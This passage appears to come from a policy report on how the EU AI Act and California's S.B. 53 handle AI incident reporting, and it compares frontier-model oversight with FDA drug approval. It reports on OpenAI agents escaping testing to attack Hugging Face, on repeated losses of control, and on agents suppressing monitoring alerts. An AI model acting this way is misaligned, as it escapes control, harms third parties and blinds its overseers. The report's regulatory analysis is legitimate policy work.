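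Legal power has not always brought better access than goodwill. By May 2026, when the Act was law but the Commission could not yet enforce this part of it, officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without gaining access to the model. Britain's institute, which had no power to demand anything, had already tested it, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* points out. The Commission's position has improved since August, but legal powers don't give it the technical staff who made developers want to work with the British. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter criticizing the Act's most demanding duties for still relying on what developers declare about themselves, and calling on the EU to build the capacity to check.

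California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. He accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, under state laws that long predate frontier AI. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. In a statement to the Associated Press, it also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

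If the figure is right, both sides of the wider dispute can use it. An investigation under existing law uncovered a number that OpenAI's voluntary reports had omitted, which supports relying on existing law rather than voluntary disclosure. But the number came out four months after the attack, and a judge has yet to decide whether a public nuisance claim can cover a company's internal tests.

### When is an incident "serious"?

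The EU's reporting duty depends on a phrase that lawyers read differently. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
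- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to set up a reporting system (DLA Piper, 2025). The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did not shut down a power grid. It may have done "serious harm to property", depending on whether broken security and stolen credentials count as property damage. The Code of Practice is clearer because it lists a serious cybersecurity breach separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused to in 2025, so Meta could more easily argue over the Act's wording.

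A second disagreement is about when the Act applies. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

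Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that it did, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Under the official's reading, for example, if an agent escaped from a test in San Francisco and attacked a company with no European business, the Commission might not be entitled to a report, even though the next escape could reach Europe.

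Even on the broadest reading, the definition covers only harms that have already happened, so it leaves out the most useful warnings. The escape that OpenAI's staff noticed in May had hurt no one, so it probably didn't have to be reported.

S.B. 53 has the same weakness. It covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk becomes real. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, but lawyers could dispute whether that qualifies. Newsom told state agencies in September to find a way to cover more losses of control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt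 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that his expert panel has since recommended broader reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, compulsory audits and a power to shut down dangerous systems.

The usual objection to a broad definition, that officials would receive too many trivial reports, is reasonable for the thousands of companies that use AI but much less so for frontier developers. If OpenAI had reported every loss of control that California alleges, the state would have received somewhat more than 80 reports, which a small office could read.

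### The comparison with drug approval

People usually look to medicines for evidence about preclearance. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a veto: the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may take the next step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this at two main points. A company needs clearance before it first tries a new drug on people. After trials on small groups and then larger ones, it needs approval to sell the drug.

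The most famous benefit of FDA drug approval came in 1960 and 1961, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug, already on sale in Europe, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. Carpenter and Ezell describe a less visible benefit, which is that companies run more tests than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own. Companies also try to keep the regulator's trust, because most of their profit comes from new drugs that it has yet to approve. Frontier AI developers depend on their next model in much the same way.

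Drug regulation also causes delays. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since then. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, so the law was probably only part of the cause. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from the trials a company has to run, and comparatively little from the agency's decision. The FDA now aims to decide on an ordinary application in about ten months. A ten-month review of a frontier model would last longer than the lag UK AISI measured between closed and open-weight models.

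The American AI Security Act relies on deadlines to limit delays. A 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems than others. An NSA team with 30 days to judge a model would be under the same pressure.

The analogy with drug approval is weakest on the matters drug regulators understand best. A drug is a fixed molecule, and doctors know many of the ways it can go wrong, such as by damaging the liver, and how to measure them, whereas a model changes with each update and with the tools users connect to it, and nobody has a complete list of what it might do. Developers can also keep their internal use of a model secret, while a new medicine is hard to sell secretly because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it. A small trial gives a fair idea of a drug's danger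 because the drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, but a model may be harmless to its first thousand users and help the next one attack a hospital. The industry's structure does suit approval regulation, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could know them all.

Drug companies need clearance before their first human trial and approval before they can sell a drug. The clearance may be easier to copy for AI because it is a check on a dangerous experiment, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an experiment. An official approving the plan for a risky cyber evaluation would need to know whether the test environment was really cut off from the internet, who was watching the agents, and how quickly the agents could be stopped, but wouldn't need to foresee everything the model might do for millions of users.
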